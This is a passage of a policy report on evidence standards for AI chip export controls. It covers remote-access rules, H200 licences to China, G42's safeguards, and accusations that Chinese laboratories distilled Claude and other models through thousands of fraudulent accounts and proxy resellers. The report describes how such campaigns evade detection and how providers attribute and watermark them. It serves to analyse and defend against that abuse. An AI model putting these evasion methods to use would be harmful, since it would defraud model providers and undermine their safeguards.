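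They had a chance to do so in January. The H200 rule printed in the Federal Register requires buyers in China to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Ten months later BIS asked data centres around the world for "robust" due diligence. A compliance officer cannot tell from either adjective how many layers of ownership to trace, or what to do when a share register is closed. BIS's May 2025 list of warning signs of chip diversion helps a seller decide when to ask more questions, but not when the answers are good enough.

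Without a shared standard, two data centres could receive the same documents from Pebble and reach opposite decisions. Lantern can keep applying to data centres until it finds a lenient one. Cautious providers may also refuse a Singaporean start-up that has Chinese founders but no Chinese parent, because they lose little by turning away one customer and could lose their supply of chips by accepting the wrong one.

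Governments face a similar uncertainty. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Four days before the filing, Singapore complained that it was getting little information about Megaspeed. It might reasonably ask what evidence would count as tolerance.

There is little time to fix this. Comments close on 19 January, 29 days before the deadline for existing rentals. A licence decision can take 90 days, so a data centre that spends its first month tracing customers might still be waiting for a decision when the deadline passes.

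BIS was justified in restricting new large rentals quickly, but it should have published at least a provisional standard of customer evidence on the same day. In a few pages, it could have told data centres to trace ownership up to a company with audited accounts, to measure the most compute a customer can use at once, and to refuse large contracts from resellers that will not show an auditor their customer lists. The data centre in Johor would then have had to refuse the Jakarta reseller unless the reseller showed an auditor its list. If the list was accurate, the auditor would have found Pebble on it, and the data centre could have added the two contracts together.

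## Conditional licences: access in return for evidence

With the remote access rule, BIS restricted large rentals first and left data centres to work out what evidence would satisfy it. It has also tried the reverse order, easing a restriction after a buyer accepts audits, reports and security rules. This gives the buyer a reason to cooperate with the checks. But BIS loses much of its power over the buyer once the chips arrive, so what it demands beforehand matters a great deal.

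### Validated end users

A validated end user is a foreign company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a new licence each time. BIS extended this long-standing programme to data centres in October 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approval covers only the items, company name and address on BIS's list, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024). BIS says that officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decide together who joins or leaves the list.

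The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 split the scheme in two. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for universal status, which covered sites in many countries. Others could apply for national status, but only if their government had an arrangement with the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set the conditions. Some limited what an operator could do. For example, a company from an allied country could put no more than 7% of its AI compute in any single country outside the allied group. Others required evidence:

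- Every February and August, the operator had to account for its chips site by site, including any that it had lost, moved or resold.
- Once a year, an accredited outside assessor had to attest that its data centres met FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security.
- The operator had to keep its records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and buildings.
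- It had to report any theft, loss or tampering during shipment within 30 days.

The guidelines even banned windows in the rooms that held the servers. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status.

These conditions came close to a full evidence standard. They specified the evidence, the assessor, the dates and the consequence, but not how many missing chips would be too many. At the fault rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar found in one fleet, an honest operator with 50,000 chips would replace about 110 between half-yearly reports. If nobody checked what happened to the faulty chips, the theft of another 50 might go unnoticed.

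The scheme was never tested in practice. BIS abandoned the diffusion rule before the baseline security conditions were due to take effect, which JD Supra dates to 15 January 2026.

### The conditions for H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered buyers in China conditional access to some chips. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200.

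Besides the sales cap, the laboratory test and the list of remote users, the exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military users or weapons work, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

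The exporter can prove some of this from its own accounts. The cap limits the processing power sold to China to half the amount of the same product sold to American customers since its launch, so every two H200s sold in the United States allow one sale to China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s.

The promise about weights is much harder to check. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has openly published the weights of many of its models. Publishing a model trained on licensed H200s would seem to break the condition, but BIS would have to find out which chips Alibaba had used to train it.

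For the laboratory test, the rule lists only performance figures, such as speed and memory, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the testing would verify a chip's "performance and security". A laboratory could therefore approve a chip whose signing key was easy to copy.

The rule requires no regular inspections, stock reports or yearly audits after delivery. BIS can still check the certifications and attach further conditions to individual licences. But as the two rules are written, a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have had to supply more evidence under the diffusion rule than a buyer in Shanghai does now. BIS expected the new policy to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies tend to produce such estimates by formula, but this one gives little reason to expect extensive documentation.

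### What BIS approved and what reached China

Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

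The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, and 75,000 for Alibaba. BIS's tables, dated 11 May, label the sales "Approved, not shipped".

Few chips seem to have followed. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take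 deliveries* added that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them.

By November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back import approvals, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Nvidia then said it had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. The policy has therefore given BIS little experience of checking chips in use there.

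The outcome also shows that conditional access works only if the buyer wants the chips more than it dislikes the conditions. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports on condition that the buyer also purchases Chinese chips. Tang and Tran warn that tighter customer checks can make a foreign government worry about espionage and push it towards its own suppliers.

The committee also objected to some of the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which uses BIS's definitions of a military user and does not mention the Defense Department's list. But BIS and the Defense Department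 may be drawing different conclusions about the same companies, and the rule does not specify what BIS must do when another department's findings change after an approval.

### The framework for G42

G42, an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, has received US approval to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. It runs its computing under controls that it developed with the American and Emirati governments. The fullest account of these controls is *Verifying the Stack* (2026) by Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm with a stake in the matter. The paper discloses that the firm's consultants helped design and build the underlying system while at another firm. Alvarez & Marsal is also the outside security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and the paper recommends giving such consultants a permanent role.

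The paper groups the controls under six headings: building and network security; customers' identity and their use of the machines; staff vetting; ownership and foreign influence; tracking chips by serial number from purchase to disposal; and monitoring and reporting. Customers should be checked before they get access, and approved for a particular project rather than for general use.

| | Diffusion rule | H200 rule | G42 framework, as Alvarez & Marsal describe it |
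|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces checks | Data centre operator | Exporter and chips; buyer mostly on paper | Operator, staff, customers and suppliers |
| How often | Stock reports twice a year, outside attestation yearly | Before export, then as BIS chooses | Continuous monitoring; no audit interval given |
| Who checks | Accredited assessor and BIS | US laboratory and BIS | Independent assurance firm; the one at KAUST has Commerce's approval |
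| Who sees the results | BIS | BIS | Described as open to the licensing authority, without details of G42's reports |

As described, the G42 framework is the most thorough of the three, because it covers both where the chips are and what customers do with them. Continuous monitoring could also catch a problem that begins the day after an annual audit. But an outsider cannot tell from the account who reviews the alarms at G42, how quickly BIS hears of them, or how many there have been.

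Alvarez & Marsal cite the speed of the computers and the quality of the models trained on them as evidence that the approach works. KAUST's machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. This is good evidence that an operator can follow strict rules and still do serious research, but not that the rules stop diversion, since a badly supervised computer could be just as fast. One of G42's machines in the paper is in Buffalo, New York, so it provides little evidence about the risk of exporting chips to the Gulf.

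According to the paper, BIS has cited the G42 framework as a model for future licence conditions. BIS's support would be some evidence in the framework's favour, although a regulator can approve a design without knowing how well it works. An auditor who had no part in the design could provide better evidence by reporting how many chips were missing, how many customers G42 had turned away, and whether test intruders got through.

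Few other buyers could easily copy the arrangement. The paper estimates that a large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months and a single-digit percentage of its total cost, or $50 million to $450 million for a $5 billion programme. G42 and KAUST also had backing from heads of state and negotiated their licence conditions individually.

The problem of checking what customers compute is still unsolved. An operator must either read the customer's data, which privacy law may forbid, or infer what the customer is computing from indirect signs, such as patterns of activity.

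### Publishing the security requirements in advance

G42 negotiated its own conditions. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes that BIS instead tell every chipmaker which security properties would qualify a chip for lighter controls, and let chipmakers compete to build chips that have them.

Burga designed the proposal around an exception in the diffusion rule that let a company in many countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A smuggler could use the exception repeatedly by setting up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each. The proposal would have cut the limit to 200 chips in places with a high smuggling risk, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

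To earn the certificate, a chip would need at least one of two features. The first would let BIS verify regularly that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country, for instance by signal timing. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden purposes such as training powerful models. Either feature would have to resist tampering, ideally forcing a smuggler to spend time or money on each chip. BIS would accept location checks after 60 days and the harder second feature after ten months.

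The exception and most of the diffusion rule no longer exist, but BIS could apply the same idea to the licences it now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It might decide faster on licences for certified chips or grant them a larger allowance. Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined state could probably defeat the protections.

Burga cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it well enough. Cloud companies then built services to meet the requirement. This supports the claim that industry responds to such offers, but encryption was an easier case because BIS could point to established technical standards, whereas there is no equally settled test of how hard it is to extract a key from an AI chip.

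Burga recognises the difficulty and therefore proposes that BIS publish goals and judge each chip model at its discretion. This would avoid locking in a bad specification, but it would weaken the incentive, because a chipmaker might spend years on a tamper-resistant design without knowing whether officials would find it "costly to circumvent". BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the test a chip must pass without prescribing its design. For example, it might certify a chip if three specialist laboratories, each given 90 days and $1 million, all fail to extract its key. Chipmakers could run the same test before applying.

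### Who certifies

BIS lacks the staff to test chips or audit hundreds of data centres, so all these arrangements rely on private companies. Burga's proposal requires the chipmaker to prove that its product is secure, perhaps by hiring outsiders to attack it or rewarding people who find flaws. Chipmakers have the necessary knowledge, but they choose which results to submit, so BIS should see failed tests as well as successful ones.

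The January 2026 rule limits conflicts of interest by barring a testing laboratory from gaining anything from the export beyond its fee. But if the exporter chooses the laboratory, a strict one can still lose customers to a lenient one. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which gives laboratories some incentive to be careful. BIS would have a stronger safeguard if it assigned laboratories at random and occasionally sent them chips that it knew did not match their description.

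The problem is harder for auditors of data centres, because they may work with one client for years and help design the controls they later judge. Alvarez & Marsal list accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability as open questions. BIS could settle the most important of these, conflicts of interest, by barring a firm from auditing any system it helped build.

### After the chips have shipped

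Officials can withdraw an approval far more easily than they can get chips back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has removed companies from the validated end-user programme before, as in its 2024 rule *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*. Removal ends licence-free deliveries to the company but leaves earlier deliveries in place. Similarly, BIS can refuse further H200s to a buyer in China that breaks its promises, but it has no power to collect those the buyer already has.

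A provider can withdraw cloud access quickly. In June 2026, after a US directive barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, the company switched both off for all customers the same day. Alvarez & Marsal present this as a reason for foreign operators to own their machines, because a computer in their own building is harder for anyone in America to cut off. Foreign ownership therefore also makes licence conditions harder to enforce.

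Burga answers the worry about failed security features by pointing out that the proposal only tightens controls, so smugglers who learned to defeat a certified chip would get no more chips than the old limit already allowed. This is true, but the proposal compares less well with a flat limit of 200 chips per company a year. A smuggler with 50 shell companies could import 10,000 chips a year under the flat limit and 85,000 if the chips had certificates. Chipmakers would have to report successful attacks immediately and BIS could revoke the certificate, but by then the smuggler might have 75,000 extra chips.

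A chip that needed a fresh digital permit every few months would solve this problem, because BIS could let the permit lapse. Burga lists such permits as a possible feature, but many foreign customers would see them as a kill switch.

Staged delivery is a less contentious option. BIS could license 75,000 chips in five batches of 15,000 and release each batch only after an auditor had accounted for the one before. A dishonest buyer could then divert at most 15,000 chips before a competent audit exposed it. The buyer would wait longer for its full order, and once the last batch was released, BIS would have nothing left to withhold unless the buyer wanted more chips later.

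### Pressure to approve

Tariff revenue may give the officials who judge the evidence another reason to approve a licence. If all the chips that BIS approved for China had sold for $25,000 each, roughly the H100 price implied by Burga's figures, the 25% tariff would have raised about $5.5 billion. BIS would not keep the money, but an administration that expects it has less reason to want licences refused.

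The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pushed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. Such approvals can be lawful, since the licensing procedure has a way to settle disagreements. The sources are anonymous, and the pressure may have come after the approvals in the House records, which end in May. But if the account is right, how strong the evidence had to be depended partly on who was asking.

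Even members of the same government disagreed on the policy. According to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said President Trump had made clear that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100. Eleven months earlier, Trump had approved the H200, a better chip.

Diplomacy can distort licensing decisions in either direction. Under the diffusion rule, a data centre with a perfect audit record could have lost its national status because its government fell out with Washington. An operator backed by a head of state might keep its licence after a bad audit because revoking it would damage an alliance.

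A written standard would make it easier to see when a president overrules BIS, though it would not prevent it. BIS could publish how many certifications it had checked, by what method, how many had failed, and how often it had approved a sale anyway, without naming buyers.

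## Distillation accusations: evidence for restricting models and their developers

A developer that is short of chips can save computing power by training its model on a stronger model's answers. American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale through fake accounts, and they want the US government to help stop it. Most of the evidence is in the records of the American companies, which compete with the developers they accuse.

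### How distillation works

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the original technique, the student's developer could see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. If the teacher assigned 70% to one word and 20% to another, the student was trained to match both figures, which taught it more than the right answer alone would. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually see only the finished text. They can still train their own model to imitate its answers to many questions, or have the commercial model score their model's attempts and reward the better ones.

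AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

Distillation is legal in itself, and AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Elon Musk has testified that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). American developers object to distillation that breaks their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to its Claude models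 in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Anthropic argues that distillation lets rivals gain new abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, and that the distilled model is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. It also says distillation undermines export controls, because answers from an American model can make up for some of the chips a Chinese developer lacks. Training the distilled model still takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic sees chip controls as part of the remedy. Its claims need checking because it would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors faced penalties.

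### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

The best-known accusation appeared on 23 February 2026 in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported attacks the same month, and Google described one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

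Anthropic published a count for each laboratory, the abilities each one sought, the general kinds of evidence it used, and one prompt similar to those it had seen. It did not publish the account records, the network addresses or the real prompts, or explain how it reached "high confidence" in its attributions. It had good reasons to withhold some of this, because the details would help distillers avoid detection and the same accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers. It said it had shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

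None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies, including the original three.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
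| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

### The White House memorandum and later action

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agency heads a memorandum accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that these actors allegedly used proxy accounts to avoid detection. Kratsios also conceded that the resulting models do not match the full abilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage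 to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The memorandum promised that the government would share information with companies, develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it did not restrict anyone. In a follow-up memo, *AI Distillation Attacks: Executive and Congressional Action Can Go Further*, the think tank IAPS complained that the memorandum named no specific penalties and did not connect distillation with chip controls.

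In a cable reported by TechRadar, the State Department asked American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. In July, Commerce officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory in September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026).

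By mid-October BIS had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43–0 in April. Under the bill, Commerce would identify companies that distil American models in this way, and an interagency committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List. The bill would also create a public list of those responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The remote access rule of November 2026 hurts several of the accused companies, but it applies to them because of where they are headquartered.

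### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic's February figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce. An investigator therefore has to show that someone ran the accounts together. Anthropic says the accounts it traced to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. This is good evidence of a common operator, but that operator may be a reseller. One proxy service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

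Resellers can also make it hard to tell which developer sent a request. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all the traffic in such a pool to Alibaba would wrongly include its rivals' requests. Other AI companies and cloud providers can check whether they see the same networks on their own systems, and Anthropic says some did.

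Payment and network records can connect the operator with a developer. A bank card shared across accounts shows who paid, although a reseller may pay for hundreds of customers. A network address shows where a connection came from, but Alibaba rents out cloud servers, so a connection from an Alibaba address may come from one of its customers. Anthropic also used request metadata, the technical information sent with each prompt. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

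A match with a named researcher is much stronger evidence than a shared address, but it does not show what the researcher was doing. The security agencies say that MiniMax used Claude's programming tool for its own software work, which would break Anthropic's rules on access from China but would not be distillation. Banks, cloud companies and internet providers hold records that could confirm an identity. American investigators can demand the records held in the United States but would need help to get those held in China.

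The pattern of queries helps distinguish distillation from other use. Anthropic published an example prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. An accounting software company might send the same instruction thousands of times a day on behalf of its customers. Anthropic bases its accusation on variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. An honest business would have little reason to spread its requests across so many accounts, though a reseller with many similar customers might produce a similar pattern.

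Zhou reports that Anthropic says its newer detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate just under that, the system would still flag nearly 10,000 out of ten million innocent accounts. Measuring the rate properly also requires knowing which flagged customers were innocent, and a company that bans an account may never find out.

Some of the best evidence is what users typed. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If the conversations show that, they are evidence of training as well as collection, and they make an innocent explanation unlikely. But only Anthropic and the user have the conversations, so an outsider has to trust the company's account or see the logs.

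### Resemblance between models

Outsiders can test a suspected student model, especially if its developer has published the weights. They can check whether its answers repeat the teacher's unusual phrases and mistakes, or even identify it as the teacher. A close resemblance suggests that the training data included the teacher's text. The developer may have picked up that text innocently, because people post AI-written answers online and share collections of them for research. Two models can also resemble each other because their developers trained them on the same books and websites.

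A lack of resemblance between two models also proves little about whether one was distilled from the other. The Jamestown Foundation describes a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China on an attempt to make distillation harder to detect, and says some Chinese research is aimed at hiding signs of distillation in the finished student model.

A provider could get better evidence by planting marks in its answers. The security agencies already advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Suppose a provider chose at random between two equally natural wordings in its answers to 30 unusual questions, sent those answers only to the suspect accounts, and gave an independent reviewer the list in advance. A model with no exposure to the answers, and no preference between the wordings, would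 match all 30 choices about once in a billion tries. A match would be strong evidence that the answers reached the model, but it would not prove that the developer ran the accounts, since the developer might have bought the answers from a reseller. A failure to match would prove little, because a model trained on the answers may not memorise such small details.

### How much the outputs helped

Even complete account records would show only what a company collected, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the company benefited. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of these exchanges, so some of the 23 million exchanges may never have been used for training. A small collection can also be valuable if a developer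 selects it carefully.

The security agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale and sophistication are reasonable evidence that the companies valued the outputs, but weak evidence of how much their models improved. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but its September report includes no results that others could check.

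Recent delays offer some indirect evidence that Chinese developers relied on distillation. Zhou reports that Anthropic's new defences cut by 90–99% the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract. If Chinese developers then fell behind, that would suggest they had relied on that text. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek, but it also attributes them to the November chip rule, and nobody has separated the two effects.

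Researchers could measure the effect more directly by training copies of one model with the same amount of compute but different data, then testing them. Suppose the original model scores 50, a copy trained on Claude's answers scores 62, and a copy trained on as many answers from a free open-weight model scores 59. Distilling Claude has added 12 points, but access to Claude accounts for only three of them. The results would depend on the model, the test and the number of answers, so the researchers would have to vary all three. They would still not learn exactly how much Claude contributed to Moonshot's latest model, because only Moonshot has its training records.

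### The Entity List test

BIS can list a company on much less evidence than a measured benefit from distillation. As in the Megaspeed case, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks: The Case for Targeted Government Intervention* quotes this test and recommends using it against Chinese distillers.

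Account records that lead to named researchers are specific facts, and officials who have seen the records and found them accurate could reasonably conclude that the records meet the test. The test does not require officials to publish the facts or calculate how much the outputs helped. Officials would still have to judge that distillation harms national security, but they could base that judgment on its likely military uses.

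At a minimum, an outside reviewer would need to choose a sample of accounts, read the original records in confidence and hear the accused company's explanation. The reviewer could also test the attribution method by mixing 50 accounts traced to Moonshot with 50 known to belong to unrelated customers of the same reseller, and asking Anthropic's analysts to sort them. If the analysts wrongly assigned ten of the unrelated accounts to Moonshot, the evidence might still justify an investigation, but hardly a sanction based on a few accounts.

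Errors in the September advisory suggest that such a review would be useful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use. A reviewer would have asked about these problems, though they do not clear either company.

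The effect of a listing would also vary by company. Alibaba, which BIS had approved to buy 75,000 advanced chips, would face a presumption of denial on future licences. A listing would change less for Z.AI, which BIS already put on the Entity List in January 2025 over alleged support for China's military modernisation. If Anthropic's account is right, that listing did not stop Z.AI from distilling Claude the following year.

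### Penalties now or measurement first

IAPS accepts that experts disagree about the threat. A teacher model's outputs do not always improve a student model, and they may not help with some important training methods. IAPS still wants the government to act now, because the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the rules and had little to fear. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Proxy services earn more by selling more access, and no single AI company can shut them all down. IAPS also points to Chinese military tenders that sought DeepSeek models.

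Besides the Entity List, IAPS recommends considering sanctions under a 2022 law on the theft of trade secrets, though it admits that applying the law to distillation would be novel. In a later memo, it asks Congress to deem companies identified as distillers to have engaged in activity connected with such theft. The government would then no longer have to prove that connection.

In an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj rejects the comparison with theft. A distiller never obtains the model's weights or code, and mostly sees answers that any customer could get, which are hard to call secret. Copyright does not help the developers either, because US law does not treat an AI system as an author. The US anti-hacking law looks more promising. Using a false identity to regain access after a ban might violate it, though breaching a website's terms generally does not.

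Sokhansanj would therefore let AI companies share information about fraudulent accounts and help prosecutors pursue the people behind them. The government would postpone stronger measures until it knew more, perhaps from a study by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The study would examine whether distillation improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether free open-weight models would give distillers the same help.

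Sokhansanj argues that distillation may matter less than people assume, because DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges in the February report yet makes some of China's strongest models. This argument has weakened, since Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, and it can see only its own traffic. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions too.

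Sokhansanj also worries that broad rules would protect AI companies from legitimate competition. Those companies trained their own models on other people's work, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them over it.

The case for acting now is convincing for fraud. Someone who opens thousands of accounts with stolen bank cards deserves a penalty whether or not the answers they collected improved a model, and courts already handle the kind of evidence needed. The case is much weaker for restricting the models themselves, which should depend on what distillation contributed. For example, a provision in the Senate's defence bill would restrict the Pentagon's use of models "substantially derived" from listed Chinese ones, including by distillation. A contractor would have to know how much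 of a model came from another model's answers, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### Tracking weights and outputs across borders

Any control on models also has to deal with how easily people can copy them. At one byte per parameter, Z.AI's 750-billion-parameter model would take up about 750 gigabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, or transfer in ten minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. An inspector at the original site would find nothing missing after someone copied the weights, whereas a smuggled chip leaves an empty slot in a server.

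Investigators can identify an exact copy of a weights file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one number in the file changes the code, and ordinary further training changes billions of numbers, so the fingerprint won't match a copy that has been trained further. An export control on weights, like the one BIS dropped in November 2026, could also do little about weights that a developer had already published.

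Outputs are harder still to control, because American companies sell them to customers around the world. If an exchange averaged 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words, all 16 million exchanges in the February report would take 64 gigabytes, about the capacity of a cheap memory stick. Nobody at a border could tell them apart from other text.

It is most practical to check the account before the model answers. Anthropic now asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity and bans those who do not. But Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and other services through which people used Claude. Many of those users may have been entitled to use Claude and would have passed an identity check.

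## Proposed international limits on training: checking what chips are used for

No international agreement limits how much compute a country may use to train an AI model, but researchers are designing ways to check compliance with such a limit. In the cases so far, governments restricted chips, rentals or companies first and left much of the checking for later. A training limit is harder to check than a chip control. A chip at its declared address with its declared owner can still be used to break the limit, so a verifier has to find out what the chip is computing.

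Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements to limit AI training. Four set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, usually counted in arithmetic operations. One, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Two others would set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. People designing the checks therefore don't know how small a violation they will have to catch.

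Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three tasks. A verifier has to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. A country could break the agreement if the verifier failed at any one of them. The eight proposals focus more on the first task than on the other two.

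### Re-running parts of a training run

At each step of training, the computer runs a batch of data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Developers save snapshots of the weights along the way so they can restart after a fault. A verifier can use the same snapshots to check whether the training happened as declared.

The fullest description of how this could work is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In outline, a check would have four steps:

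1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of the code, the data, the order of the data and the random starting weights. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a file, but the developer can't change the file later without changing the fingerprint.
2. During training, the developer hands over a fingerprint of each snapshot.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between one snapshot and the next.
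4. For each one, the developer loads the opening snapshot, the data and the code onto a secure computer. The computer checks their fingerprints, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the closing snapshot.

In the last step, matching fingerprints prove only that nobody has altered the records since the developer made them, so the verifier also needs to repeat the computation to test whether the records were true. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the same two checks in a system for companies that pay someone else to customise a model.

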